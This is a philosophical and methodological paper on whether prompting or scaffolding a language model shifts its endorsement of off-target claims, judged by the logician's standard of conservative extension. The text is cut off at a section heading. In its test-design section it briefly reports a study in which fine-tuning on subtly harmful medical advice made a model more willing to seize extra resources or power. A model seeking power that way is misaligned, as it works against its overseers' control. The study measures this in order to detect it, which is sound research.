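# Whether Prompting or Scaffolding a Language Model Changes What It Endorses on Other Claims

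## What is being asked

Prompting and scaffolding are two ways of changing how a large language model behaves without retraining it. Prompting adds text to the model's input. Scaffolding surrounds the model with other software, such as a search tool or a required format for its reasoning. Developers usually add either one for a narrow purpose, such as keeping a shop's chatbot on the subject of the shop or making a model work through a sum before it gives the total. But the model may then also answer differently on matters the addition wasn't about. Each new answer may or may not follow from what the developer added.

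### How a model produces an answer

In the strict sense, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes how engineers build a chatbot around this function. An inner loop draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. An outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the model's replies. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same throughout. Only the context, which is the whole text so far, changes from one step to the next. Because the inner loop draws tokens at random, the same question can get different answers.

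A system prompt is text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The application's developer usually writes it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should act, ranks messages by role. System messages, which come from OpenAI, outrank the developer's messages, which outrank the user's. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. In ordinary usage, "system prompt" covers both system and developer messages, and users generally see neither. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, point out that system-level instructions persist because training procedures prioritise some instructions over others.

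A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, either because someone asked for it or because the model was trained to write it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model that does this by default a "reasoning system". Some of OpenAI's models write the reasoning in a hidden message, and users see at most a summary. The reasoning becomes part of the context, so the final answer depends on it as it does on the rest of the context.

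The same glossary defines a scaffold as additional software that helps a model perform a task, such as a calculator. The word also covers retrieved documents, notes the model keeps for itself, a fixed reasoning format, or a second model to argue with. Much of this reaches the model as text. For example, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that builds a new system prompt at the start of each session and includes some sections only if the working environment calls for them. Six subsystems then keep the context filled. The effect of a scaffold is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the prompts inside it.

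### Endorsement, and why it is not belief

Put a claim to a model a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, and ask whether it is true. The share of "true" answers estimates a probability. Call that probability the model's endorsement of the claim $q$ in the context $c$:

$$E(q \mid c) = \Pr(\text{the model answers that } q \text{ is true} \mid c)$$

For moral and political claims, the answer may be "right" or "I agree" instead of "true". The effect of a prompt on a claim is the difference between $E$ with the prompt and $E$ at baseline, when the same model answers the same questions without the prompt. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same quantity in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* and call it "stated belief". They add in a footnote that what a model states may not match any inner belief it has. Psychologists have long known that people's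 answers can also differ from their beliefs, because people adjust their answers to look good.

Endorsement, then, is a disposition to answer. Whether it amounts to belief depends on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), representationalists hold that a believer has a stored representation that plays the right role in thinking. Counting answers cannot establish that a model has such a representation. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions, such as assenting to it, being surprised if it turns out false, and relying on it in making plans. Endorsement captures only the assent. It could mislead even about a person's beliefs, as in the encyclopedia's example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet.

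The literature is split on whether language models can have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys a range of theories and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents, which are systems built around a language model, to have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have internal states that represent the world, but raises the worry that none of these states meets the minimum for being a belief, since the standard of correctness for a belief is truth. Shanahan holds that the word "belief" needs less caution as a system gains senses and ways of acting. Endorsement can be measured without settling this question.

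It is also unclear whose belief it would be. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) lists several candidates: the base model, an individual instance (the model together with the text in its context), or the model while it plays a particular persona. If the believer is the instance, a new system prompt creates a different believer rather than changing an existing one's mind. Endorsement avoids this question because a model always endorses a claim in some context, but the baseline is a context too. It contains at least the wording of the question, and it may contain system messages that OpenAI inserts without the developer's knowledge. A baseline answer is therefore a point of comparison, and is no more what the model "really" thinks than an answer given in any other context.

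### The electric-car prompt

Suppose a car company wants its chatbot to stop hedging when customers ask about emissions, so it adds one sentence to the system prompt: "Over their lifetime, electric cars are better for the climate than petrol cars." That sentence is the target claim, the one the company means to affect.

The claim that replacing a petrol car with an electric one lowers lifetime emissions is an entailed claim. It follows from the target claim together with things the model very likely endorses already, such as that "better for the climate" means lower greenhouse gas emissions and that the owner will drive about as much as before. (A careful tester would word the claim to exclude scrapping a nearly new petrol car, which is a different matter.) If a model comes to endorse the target claim, a rise in its endorsement of the entailed claim is warranted.

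"The minimum wage should rise" is an associated claim. It doesn't follow logically from the claim about electric cars and emissions, but the same people defend both in much political writing, and a model trained on that writing could easily have learned to associate them. "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" is an unrelated claim because it has no logical or familiar social connection to electric cars.

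Whether a claim is entailed by the target claim or only associated with it can depend on the model. For example, "governments should subsidise electric cars" follows from the target claim only with a further premise, roughly that governments should subsidise whatever is better for the climate. The subsidy claim is entailed for a model that endorses this premise at baseline, but only associated for a model that rejects it. In the second case, a rise in endorsement of the subsidy claim would need some other explanation.

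Spillover is an unwanted change in the model's endorsement of associated or unrelated claims, larger than sampling noise and a placebo prompt (a text of similar length with no relevant content) would produce.

### Making explicit or altering

There are two rival descriptions of what the company's sentence does. One is that it only makes explicit what the model was already committed to, an idea that logicians make precise with the notion of a conservative extension. On this description, the model already accepted that if electric cars are better for the climate, then switching to one lowers emissions. The prompt supplied the claim that they are better, and the model drew the conclusion. Philosophers associate believing P with a disposition to assent to Q once someone shows that P implies Q, and the prompt does little more than trigger that disposition. If the model previously leaned the other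 way on electric cars, the prompt has also added the target claim, and the description applies to everything else.

The rival description is that the prompt changes how the model judges. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that changing only the prompt, while keeping the model, input and sampling procedure fixed, changes how the model interprets the input, which information it puts first and what kind of response seems appropriate. In the chatbot's case, the sentence about cars might hint at what sort of speaker is talking, and the model might then answer as that sort of speaker would on wages as well.

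| Claim | If the prompt only makes explicit | If the prompt alters |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed: replacing a petrol car with an electric one lowers lifetime emissions | Endorsement rises as far as the rise in the target claim warrants | Endorsement probably rises too |
| Associated: the minimum wage should rise | No change beyond noise | Endorsement may move, most likely upwards |
| Unrelated: the Danube flows into the Black Sea | No change beyond noise | Probably no change, unless the prompt has shifted something general, such as how readily the model answers "true" |

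The entailed claim does little to separate the two descriptions, because endorsement of it should rise under either one. The minimum wage claim separates them better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model endorses a higher minimum wage in 60 of 100 runs at baseline, about 60 with a placebo prompt, and 75 with the company's sentence. The making-explicit description does not explain the extra 15 well. A figure of 60 with the company's sentence would be weaker evidence against the altering description, because someone who favours it could reply that this prompt was too weak, or that the alteration showed up on some claim nobody asked about.

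Answers on the target claim are poor evidence either way, since a model with the sentence in its context can copy it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a human case. Robin reads the line "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. This isn't odd, because reading a line aloud does not commit her to it. If she had asserted the line, the same words would have been absurd. A chatbot that repeats the company's sentence could be doing something like reading aloud or something like asserting. One sign of mere recitation would be a jump in endorsement of the target claim with no change in endorsement of the entailed claim, though neither description fits that result well.

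### An instruction that asserts nothing

The company's sentence makes a claim, so one can ask what follows from it. But many additions, such as "Think step by step before you answer", have no target claim that could entail other claims or be associated with them.

Arithmetic is an easy case. A model that has to answer at once might get 17 × 24 wrong, but reach 408 if told to work through the steps. The steps lead to a result that the rules of arithmetic already fixed, so it would be strange to say that the instruction changed the model's commitments about multiplication.

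Suppose instead that the instruction raises endorsement of a higher minimum wage from 60 runs in 100 to 75. The reasoning text might mention that better pay reduces staff turnover, weigh this against the risk of job losses and come down in favour. If the model endorses each of those points at baseline, and also accepts the step from them to the conclusion when shown that step alone, there is a fair case that the reasoning made an implicit view explicit. If the text relies on a premise that the model rejects at baseline, that case fails. An intermediate possibility is that a first sentence favours higher pay partly by chance and then influences the rest, much as the company's sentence might, because the text enters the context as the model writes it. An instruction that asserts nothing can therefore lead a model to supply its own assertions. Weighing turnover against job losses is also not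 deduction, and the model's earlier endorsements may not settle the result, in which case the reasoning did not make an existing view explicit.

### Who needs the answer

This question matters to evaluators because they rarely test a model without additions. They fix a format, assign a role or run the model inside an agent, and then report the result as the model's view or level of safety. That is reasonable if the additions only make explicit what the model already endorses. If they change what it endorses, the result describes the model and the additions together. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cautiously attributes any measured effect to the whole scaffold, because each scaffold includes its own internal prompts. Smolin and Wilder note that tests for deception presuppose some account of what the model believes, so it matters a good deal which prompt the tester used to elicit those beliefs.

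The car company's concern is more practical. It asked for a firmer line on cars and does not want its chatbot to take a firmer line on wages. OpenAI's rules draw a similar boundary. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the *Model Spec* lets developers and users explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference only from what it thinks the person wants to hear. The question also matters to regulators. Neumann and colleagues describe how a US executive order on "woke AI" and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat system prompts as something governments can inspect and constrain. An inspector who read the company's prompt would find one sentence about cars and could not tell from it whether the chatbot's answers on wages had changed too.

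The problem is hardest to solve for researchers who use reasoning text as evidence. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, run their models with reasoning off and on, and examine the reasoning traces for signs of how the models judge a sentence. The traces are the most readable record available, but they exist only when the model has reasoned in writing. If the writing changes the judgement, the trace records how the model reached the changed judgement, and may be a poor guide to how the same model judges without reasoning in writing first.

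## A standard from logic for making inferences explicit

Claiming that a prompt only makes explicit what a model already accepted requires a test of "already accepted" that doesn't depend on how natural the new answers look. Logicians face a similar problem when they add a new word to a formal language, and they usually test whether the result is a conservative extension of the original.

### Conservative extensions

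In logic, a theory is a set of sentences together with everything we can prove from them. Suppose a small theory has one relation, "is a parent of", and two facts: Anna is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Cara. If we add the word "grandparent", defined as a parent of a parent, we can prove that Anna is a grandparent of Cara. But every provable sentence that doesn't contain "grandparent" was already provable, so the larger theory is a conservative extension of the smaller one.

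Suppose someone also adds the rule that every grandparent has at least two children. Since Anna is a grandparent, she must be a parent of at least two people. This extension is nonconservative because that conclusion does not contain the word "grandparent" and the original two facts do not imply it.

In symbols, let $X \vdash A$ mean that $A$ is provable from the premises $X$ in the old system, and $X \vdash' A$ that it is provable in the new one. For all $X$ and $A$ in the old language:

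- the new system is an extension if $X \vdash A$ implies $X \vdash' A$ (nothing is lost);
- the extension is conservative if $X \vdash' A$ implies $X \vdash A$ (nothing is gained).

Logicians also use a restricted form, in which the new system proves no sentence in a chosen set that the old system couldn't already prove. A test of prompts needs this form because nobody can ask a model about every possible sentence.

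### Tonk and Belnap's requirement

Many philosophers of logic think that the rules for using a logical word fix its meaning. Hjortland and Standefer, in *Inferentialism, Structure, and Conservativeness*, call this view logical inferentialism. For "and", the rules are that one may infer "p and q" from p together with q, and may infer either part from the whole. But if rules are enough to give a word meaning, it seems that anyone can make up a word by making up rules. Arthur Prior attacked the view on this point in "The Runabout Inference Ticket" (1960), with an invented connective called "tonk". It has two rules:

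- from p, infer "p tonk q";
- from "p tonk q", infer q.

The first rule has the pattern of a rule for "or", and the second has the pattern of a rule for "and". Together they allow this proof:

1. The Danube flows into the Black Sea. (premise)
2. The Danube flows into the Black Sea tonk the Moon is made of cheese. (from 1, by the first rule)
3. The Moon is made of cheese. (from 2, by the second rule)

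Any other sentence could stand in the third line, so a single premise now proves everything.

Restall (2007), in *proof theory and meaning*, compares two diagnoses of what is wrong with tonk. J. T. Stevenson argued that no truth table fits it. When p is true and q is false, the first rule requires "p tonk q" to be true and the second requires it to be false. That is correct, but it relies on truth tables to fix meaning, which inferentialists wanted to avoid. Nuel Belnap's diagnosis, in "Tonk, Plonk and Plink" (1962), uses only rules. He argued that nobody defines a connective from nothing, because we already have views about what follows from what. He therefore required that "the extension must be conservative", meaning that a new connective may make new inferences provable only if those inferences contain the connective. Tonk fails this requirement because it makes the inference from the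 Danube to the Moon provable, although that inference doesn't contain tonk and had no proof before.

Restall's point, which matters for prompts, is that someone whose earlier commitments clash with tonk can either reject tonk or revise those commitments. Belnap's test detects the clash, but the clash counts against tonk only for someone who keeps the earlier commitments.

"And" passes the test in ordinary systems because a proof that forms "p and q" and then extracts p already contained p, so one can delete the detour. With tonk, the detour is the only route to q. Michael Dummett called the right fit between the two kinds of rule harmony. Looking at a connective's own rules is not enough to check for it, as Hjortland and Standefer show with a connective written "•". One may infer • if assuming it leads to a contradiction, and one may infer a contradiction from • used twice. There is a recipe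 for removing each detour through •, but the recipe can go on producing new detours forever, and • makes the whole system inconsistent. Conservativeness depends on what else is in the system. If the same is true of prompts, then reading a prompt cannot establish that it is conservative, and the same prompt may be conservative for one model and not for another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* (2010) describes problems with treating conservativeness as sufficient for a connective to exist. Belnap himself considered "plonk", whose only rule lets one infer "A plonk B" from B. Plonk is conservative, but this rule leaves most of its behaviour open.

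### Brandom's reason

Robert Brandom, following Dummett, accepts Belnap's requirement and adds a reason based on the purpose of logical words. In a passage from *Articulating Reasons* (2000) that Hjortland and Standefer quote, he argues that nonconservative rules would license new inferences among old claims, and that this "alters the contents associated with the old vocabulary".

Brandom's argument starts from inferences that are good because of what the words mean, such as the one from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet". He calls these material inferences and holds that they determine the content of the claims they connect. Logical words let people state such inferences as claims. "If it is raining, the streets will be wet" states an inference that speakers previously made without stating it. Suppose that adding "if" also made it correct to infer "the buses will be late" from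 "it is raining", an inference no one had accepted before. On Brandom's view, the content of "it is raining" would have changed, so "if" would not merely have expressed the content that claim already had.

The claim that the content changed assumes that inferences determine content. Someone who thinks that "it is raining" gets its meaning from rain will say that the content stayed the same and speakers just adopted a new opinion about buses. Even so, the practice now contains an inference it lacked before, so it was wrong to describe the new word as only making the practice explicit. That weaker conclusion is enough for a test of prompts.

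### Three versions for a model

A prompt rarely adds vocabulary, so the nearest counterpart to the new word is the target claim. The counterpart to the old language is a list $O$ of off-target claims, including entailed, associated and unrelated ones. Let $A(0)$ be the claims in $O$ that the model endorses in more than half of its baseline runs, and $A(p)$ those it endorses in more than half of its runs under the prompt $p$. The prompt produces an extension only if $A(p)$ contains every claim in $A(0)$, and the extension is conservative only if $A(p)$ contains no others.

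**The strict version** allows neither:

$$A(p) = A(0)$$

This standard is easy to check but too strict for a prompt that contains a claim, because a model that accepts the car company's sentence about electric cars should also accept what follows from it.

**The consequence version** allows changes that logic requires or permits. Let $B$ be all the test claims that the model endorses at baseline, on target or off, and let $t$ be the target claim if the prompt contains one. Add $t$ to $B$. The result may be inconsistent, so define a *repair* as a largest consistent part of it: a part that contains $t$ and to which one cannot restore any missing claim without contradiction. (If the prompt contains no claim, take a repair of $B$ alone.) Let $\mathrm{Cn}(R)$ be everything that follows from $R$. The prompt passes if there is some repair $R$ for which

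$$A(p) \setminus A(0) \subseteq \mathrm{Cn}(R) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(A(0) \setminus A(p)\big) \cap \mathrm{Cn}(R) = \varnothing$$

The model may gain only claims that follow from the repair and may lose only claims that don't. When the set is consistent, the only repair is the whole set, so the model may gain consequences of the set but may not lose any claims.

**The tolerance version** is for changes that majority answers conceal. If endorsement of a higher minimum wage goes from 60 runs in 100 to 75, the claim is in both $A(0)$ and $A(p)$, and the prompt passes the other two versions. A probabilistic version instead requires, for each claim $q$ on which the target claim has no logical bearing,

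$$|E(q \mid p) - E(q \mid 0)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $E$ is endorsement, 0 stands for the baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the tester sets with sampling noise in mind.

Entailed claims need different limits. Suppose $t$ and a background claim $r$ together entail $q$, and that under the prompt the model endorses $t$ in 95 runs of 100 and $r$ in 90. At most 15 runs can lack one or the other. A model that always draws the inference will therefore endorse $q$ in at least 85:

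$$E(q \mid p) \ge E(t \mid p) + E(r \mid p) - 1$$

If the prompt affects $q$ only by bringing the model to accept $t$ in runs where it otherwise wouldn't, then endorsements of $q$ can rise by at most about as much as endorsements of $t$. If endorsements of $t$ rise from 70 to 95, those of $q$ could rise by up to about 25, and a rise of 40 would need another explanation. These limits apply to shares of answers, not confidence, since a model that is only mildly confident might give the same answer every time.

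Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove an exact counterpart for an idealised model. They represent the model as a collection of possible situations, each with a probability, and define a claim's probability as the total probability of the situations in which it is true. Adding only new terms with fixed definitions leaves the probability of every claim in the old language exactly the same. For a real model, $\varepsilon$ has to be greater than zero, so a prompt could move a hundred claims in the same direction, each by slightly less than $\varepsilon$, and still meet the standard.

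### Hard cases

Suppose a model that has to answer immediately endorses "Reykjavik is further north than Helsinki" and "Helsinki is further north than Oslo" in nearly every run, but endorses "Reykjavik is further north than Oslo" in only 45 of 100. With a chain of thought, it combines the first two claims and endorses the third in every run. The strict version counts this as a failure because the model gained an endorsement. That verdict seems wrong, since drawing out a missed consequence is a very clear case of making something explicit. The consequence version gives the better answer, and so does the tolerance version, provided that the tester treats the third claim as entailed instead of expecting its endorsement rate to stay at 45%.

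A contradiction is harder. Suppose that a model endorses all four of these claims when asked about them separately:

- It is always wrong to break a promise.
- It is always wrong to let a stranger drown when one could save them.
- A person always has at least one option that isn't wrong.
- Someone could be in a position to save a drowning stranger only by breaking a promise.

The four claims cannot all be true. A chain of thought brings them together, and the model gives up the one about promises. The strict version of the standard fails the model for losing that claim. A cruder version, based on logical consequence without repairs, would allow every gain and forbid every loss, because in classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction. With repairs, the model may drop any one of the four and keep the other three, but it may not also start endorsing lower taxes. However, the model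 would also have passed if it had dropped the claim about drowning instead. The conflict was implicit in the baseline endorsements, but the choice of what to give up may not have been. If the model endorsed the promise claim in 55 runs and each of the others in 98, the baseline arguably settled that choice too. If it endorsed all four in 98 runs, the reasoning made the contradiction explicit and then added a decision about which claim to drop.

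Both the strict version and the consequence version can rule out reasonable responses to evidence. Suppose a scaffold retrieves a report of a large trial in which a drug did no better than a placebo, and endorsement of "the drug works" falls from 80 runs to 30. The drop looks reasonable, but neither version allows it, because the report doesn't logically imply that the drug is useless. One remedy is to ask the model at baseline whether the drug would probably work if a large trial had found no benefit. If the model answers no, it already endorsed a conditional that allows the change. It would presumably reject "if electric cars are better for the climate, the minimum wage should rise", so the remedy would still rule out a change based on that unrelated claim. But asking the conditional question also puts its first half into the context, where any stray association could influence the answer.

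Alpay and Alakkad can say exactly what new information an example in a prompt provides. One simple rule they study turns a pair of numbers $(x, y)$ into the remainder when $ax + by$ is divided by 5, where the model doesn't know $a$ or $b$. The example $(1, 0) \to 2$ shows that $a = 2$. A second example, $(2, 0) \to 4$, adds nothing, because the first already determined $a$. But $(0, 1) \to 3$ eliminates four of the five possible values of $b$. By their definition, the redundant example is a conservative step, and an informative one never is. A retrieved report that gives a model new information is therefore nonconservative by design, even when the model responds to it perfectly. Such a step does more than make existing commitments explicit, but it can still be warranted, just as someone who meets a nonconservative connective may decide to revise their old commitments.

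### Objections

**Models are not closed under consequence.** A theory contains everything that follows from it, but a model can endorse two claims and reject what they jointly imply, as in the Oslo case. This undermines Belnap's own justification for his test, which assumes that "we already had all the universally valid deducibility-statements" before the new word was added. Where that assumption fails, a new conclusion in old words might repair the old system. Restall gives an example from Lemmon's textbook *Beginning Logic*, in which the only way to get from p to "if q then p" is to form a conjunction such as "p and q" and then infer p from it. Either the textbook's rules for "if" were incomplete, or its rules for "and" fail Belnap's test. A chain of thought could play the same role as "and" does here, letting the model reach a conclusion it should have been able to reach anyway.

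The consequence version answers the objection by measuring changes against what follows from $B$ instead of against $B$ itself. This standard is generous, because a model that endorses the axioms of arithmetic may then gain any theorem, even one whose proof runs to hundreds of pages, and it would be odd to say that the model had accepted such a theorem. A tester can tighten the standard by allowing only those consequences that the model reaches through steps it accepts one at a time. Closure can also fail for a coherent reasoner, because endorsement comes in degrees. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 90% probability of losing, but the claim "every ticket will lose" is certainly false. Alpay and Alakkad prove closure for their idealised models, but only for claims with a probability of exactly 1. The result follows from their definitions, and they don't claim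 that a trained network works this way inside.

**Ordinary inference is defeasible.** From "the shop opens at nine on weekdays" and "tomorrow is Tuesday", a model may conclude that the shop will be open at ten tomorrow. If the system prompt adds that tomorrow is a public holiday, the model should withdraw that conclusion, even though neither premise has become false. Such inference is nonmonotonic, meaning an extra premise can cancel a conclusion. Under the consequence version, the withdrawal counts as a loss, so the prompt fails the test.

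I think the best reply is already in the definition of conservative extension, which compares what follows from given premises rather than bare lists of conclusions.

The shop's opening hours can support one conclusion on their own and a different one when combined with the holiday, even if the model's standards of inference stay the same. The conclusions the model draws from each set of premises should therefore stay fixed. This standard is better but requires more testing, because the tester has to ask about combinations of premises as well as single claims.

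**Meaning may be holistic.** If the meaning of a claim depends on its connections to all the others, then any new endorsement changes every meaning a little, and no old vocabulary keeps a fixed meaning for the comparison. Hjortland and Standefer describe a milder holism, on which logical words get their content only as part of a complete system. A holist of this kind can accept a nonconservative connective. Holism is a limited problem for a test of prompts, because the tester can still put the same sentence to the model under both conditions and count the answers without deciding whether the sentence meant the same thing each time. But the tester can't then conclude that the prompt changed the content of a claim rather than the model's opinion of it. Holism also makes it harder to separate entailed claims from associated ones, because it is less clear which inferences belong to the meaning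 of a claim and which rest on other opinions.

**The verdict depends on the background system.** The standard example is Peirce's law:

$$((A \to B) \to A) \to A$$

It contains no connective except "if". In ordinary natural deduction, where each proof has one conclusion, the rules for "if" do not suffice to prove it. Adding classical negation makes it provable, so classical negation is nonconservative there. Dummett and others took this as evidence that classical negation is defective. But Hjortland and Standefer point out that the result is different in a sequent calculus with multiple conclusions. On Restall's reading of that system, $X \Rightarrow Y$ means that one cannot coherently assert everything in $X$ while denying everything in $Y$. The rules for "if" then give a short proof:

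1. $A \Rightarrow A$
2. $A \Rightarrow B, A$ (an extra denial does not restore coherence)
3. $\Rightarrow A \to B,\ A$ (one cannot deny both "if A then B" and A)
4. $(A \to B) \to A \Rightarrow A$ (from 3 and 1, merging two copies of A)
5. $\Rightarrow ((A \to B) \to A) \to A$

Since "if" now proves the law unaided, adding negation proves nothing new about "if", and negation is conservative.

Other verdicts also depend on the system. Restall shows that even "and" is nonconservative in a system that forbids unused premises, because it lets one prove q from p and q together by a route that appears to use both. *The Meaning of Tonk* discusses a conservative tonk in a system without the cut rule, which lets one chain proofs together. There, p still proves "p tonk q", and "p tonk q" still proves q, but the two steps cannot be chained into a proof of q from p.

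For a model, the background includes the answer format and whatever reasoning the baseline allows. Adding "Think step by step" may be nonconservative over a baseline of immediate answers but change nothing for a model that reasons at length by default, so the baseline should be reported as part of the result. Logic's structural rules also suggest what to check. One such rule, weakening, says that a proof stays valid when an unused premise is added. A placebo prompt roughly tests whether a model's answers conform to this rule.

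### Logic added to a position that changes

The logic that Hlobil and Brandom (2025) call NMMS, for NonMonotonic MultiSuccedent, combines defeasible inference with a proof of conservativeness. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) summarises NMMS and builds a dialogue system on it. NMMS starts from a material base, which consists of a set of simple sentences and a relation between sets of them. The relation holds between $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ when asserting everything in $\Gamma$ while denying everything in $\Delta$ is incoherent. Extra premises may defeat an inference, and good inferences need not chain together. The only requirement, Containment, is that asserting and denying the same sentence is always incoherent.

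NMMS then adds "if", "and", "or" and "not". Hlobil and Brandom prove that the enlarged system includes all of classical logic, can express every inference in the base as a sentence, and adds no new inferences among the simple sentences. This result makes Brandom's idea of expression rigorous and shows that defeasibility and conservativeness are compatible.

Elenchus is a method for producing a material base. A person, the respondent, makes commitments and denials about a topic, and a language model proposes tensions, which are claims that some of these don't fit together. If the respondent resolves a tension by retracting or refining something, the system records the underlying inference as accepted. The respondent can also contest the tension, in which case the system drops it. A 786-line prompt defines the model's role.

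Allen tried it on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The respondent had co-edited the family of specifications that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten initial commitments and raised seven challenges, six of which matched design problems that the standard's developers had documented elsewhere. The respondent withdrew one commitment, that the relation "wasDerivedFrom" was enough to identify the same entity across contexts, after the model's challenges showed what that relation could not express. The session ended with 19 commitments and nine accepted inferences.

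The proof of conservativeness covers adding logical words to the finished base, but not the dialogue that produced the base. The dialogue ended with nine more commitments than it started with, and one was withdrawn along the way. By any of the three versions, this is a revised position unless the new commitments all followed from the old ones, which is unlikely because they answered questions that the text had left open. Allen is careful to describe the case study as a test of structuring an expert's knowledge, not of discovering tensions the expert had missed.

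Allen also ran an automated reasoner over the result. The base contained an inference from the claim that entities have fixed aspects to the claim that their identity depends on context, and another from that second claim to the claim that the standard's expanded terms are useful. It did not contain the inference from the first claim to the third, which was still missing after the reasoner added the logical words, as the theorem predicts. This gap is weak evidence about the expert's thinking, because the base by definition contains only the inferences that the expert accepted and those that Containment requires. An inference can therefore be absent simply because no one raised it.

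Elenchus records changes in a person's commitments, not in the model's endorsements as a study of a prompted chatbot would. It also has one party propose a conflict and another decide whether it is real. A chain of thought lacks this safeguard because a model reasoning alone does both.

### Prompts as a change in what is preferred

Alpay and Alakkad offer a formal account of prompts in which nonconservative effects are normal. They treat a prompt as hard content, which rules situations out, plus a ranking, which makes some of the remaining situations preferable to others. The prompt's conclusions are the claims true in all the most preferred situations. If the ranking treats every situation alike, the conclusions are only what the content and the background imply. A ranking that favours some situations can yield conclusions that the content does not imply.

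There is a softer version that yields probabilities. Each situation $s$ that fits the hard content gets the weight

$$w(s) \propto \mu(s)\, e^{-\beta r(s)}$$

where $\mu(s)$ is its probability beforehand, $r(s)$ is its rank (lower is better) and $\beta$ sets how much rank matters. Take the invented minimum-wage figures again, and suppose for simplicity that the model's answers match these probabilities. Situations in which the minimum wage should rise have a total probability of 0.6, and the others have 0.4. If the sentence about electric cars makes the others half as weighty, the new probability is $0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$. The hard content of the sentence never touched wages, and the entire shift came from the ranking.

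Adding instructions can remove conclusions too. When two prompts are combined in this account, the hard content accumulates, but the later prompt's ranking takes priority. Suppose one instruction asks for cautious financial advice, and in every preferred situation people should keep their emergency savings out of shares. A later instruction to talk like a bold trader could change which situations are preferred, so that the conclusion about savings no longer follows, even though the later instruction doesn't contradict it. Alpay and Alakkad prove that appending a prompt preserves every earlier conclusion exactly when everything true in all the previously preferred situations is also true in all the newly preferred ones.

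As an explanation of real models, this account is too flexible. With a free choice of ranking, one can reproduce almost any shift in probabilities after the fact, including no shift at all. The account is more informative when the ranking must stay fixed, because adding a sentence that is already true in every preferred situation then changes no conclusions. One could test this by adding to the system prompt a claim that the model endorses in every baseline run, and checking whether its answers to other questions move more than they do with a placebo prompt. If they do, the content of the claim is an unlikely cause, because the model already accepted it.

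## How to build the test

Researchers can test for spillover by asking a model the same questions with and without the prompt and comparing the answers. But answers also change for other reasons. They vary from run to run, and swapping the order of the answer options can change them more than a system prompt does.

### Fix the model and its settings

The tester starts by fixing the model version and the decoding settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random each token choice is. The tester also keeps the reasoning setting the same, because whether the model reasons before it answers can change the results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model further on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked whether it would take extra resources or power for itself. With reasoning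 off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning on, the gap was about 1 point, which is within noise. Training caused this shift, not a prompt, but a tester who changed a prompt and the reasoning setting together could easily confuse their effects.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. A model that would otherwise answer "true" in 51 of 100 runs then answers "true" every time, so a fall from 51 to 49 looks like a complete reversal, while a rise from 60 to 75 doesn't show up. Setting the temperature to zero can also change averages. In Miller's example, a model's rates of answering "true" are spread evenly between a third and one, and they average 67% at ordinary temperature and 75%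 at zero.

A temperature of zero doesn't remove all the noise either, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on what else the machine is processing. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) ran an unchanged model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its benchmark answers switched between right and wrong. Using different hardware or serving software raised that to between 2.4% and 2.8%. It is therefore best to run every condition on the same machines in the same period.

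### Write the claims first

The tester should write all the claims, and sort them into target, entailed, associated and unrelated, before seeing any answers. Otherwise the tester can find spillover just by picking the claims that happened to move. Kaplan's study shows how much selection can matter. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run, picked the two that had shifted most clearly, and wrote new questions for them. On self-interest, the drop was about 18 points in the preliminary run and 12 on the new questions. The average over all seven kinds did not move in the preliminary run, which is a good reason to report each kind of claim separately.

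For the electric-car prompt, the unrelated claims should come from many subjects, such as rivers, cooking, chess and grammar. They should include some on which the model is undecided, since those flip most easily. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found that its answers to 5,604 of them were either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions included more than 85% of the flips that appeared when they later compressed the model. Dropping stable claims makes the test smaller, but a test made up of undecided claims exaggerates how often the prompt flips claims in general. Anyone who selects claims this way should use separate baseline runs for the selection and state what share of the original list was kept.

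Deciding which claims are entailed is harder, because for some, such as the one about subsidies for electric cars, the answer depends on what else the model endorses. The model can help sort the claims, but only at baseline, because a prompt about cars might change which claims the model labels as following from a claim about cars. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models whether one sentence followed from another. The models labelled the same pairs differently depending on whether the prompt emphasised support, contradiction or missing information.

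Human labelers have a related weakness. Someone who supports both electric cars and a higher minimum wage may feel that one follows from the other, which is the association the test is supposed to detect. I would have several people with different politics label the claims independently, without seeing the model's answers, and would use its baseline answers to check which background premises it endorses. The tester can then report the result twice, once counting the claims the labelers disagree on as entailed and once counting them as associated.

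### Ask each claim alone, in several forms

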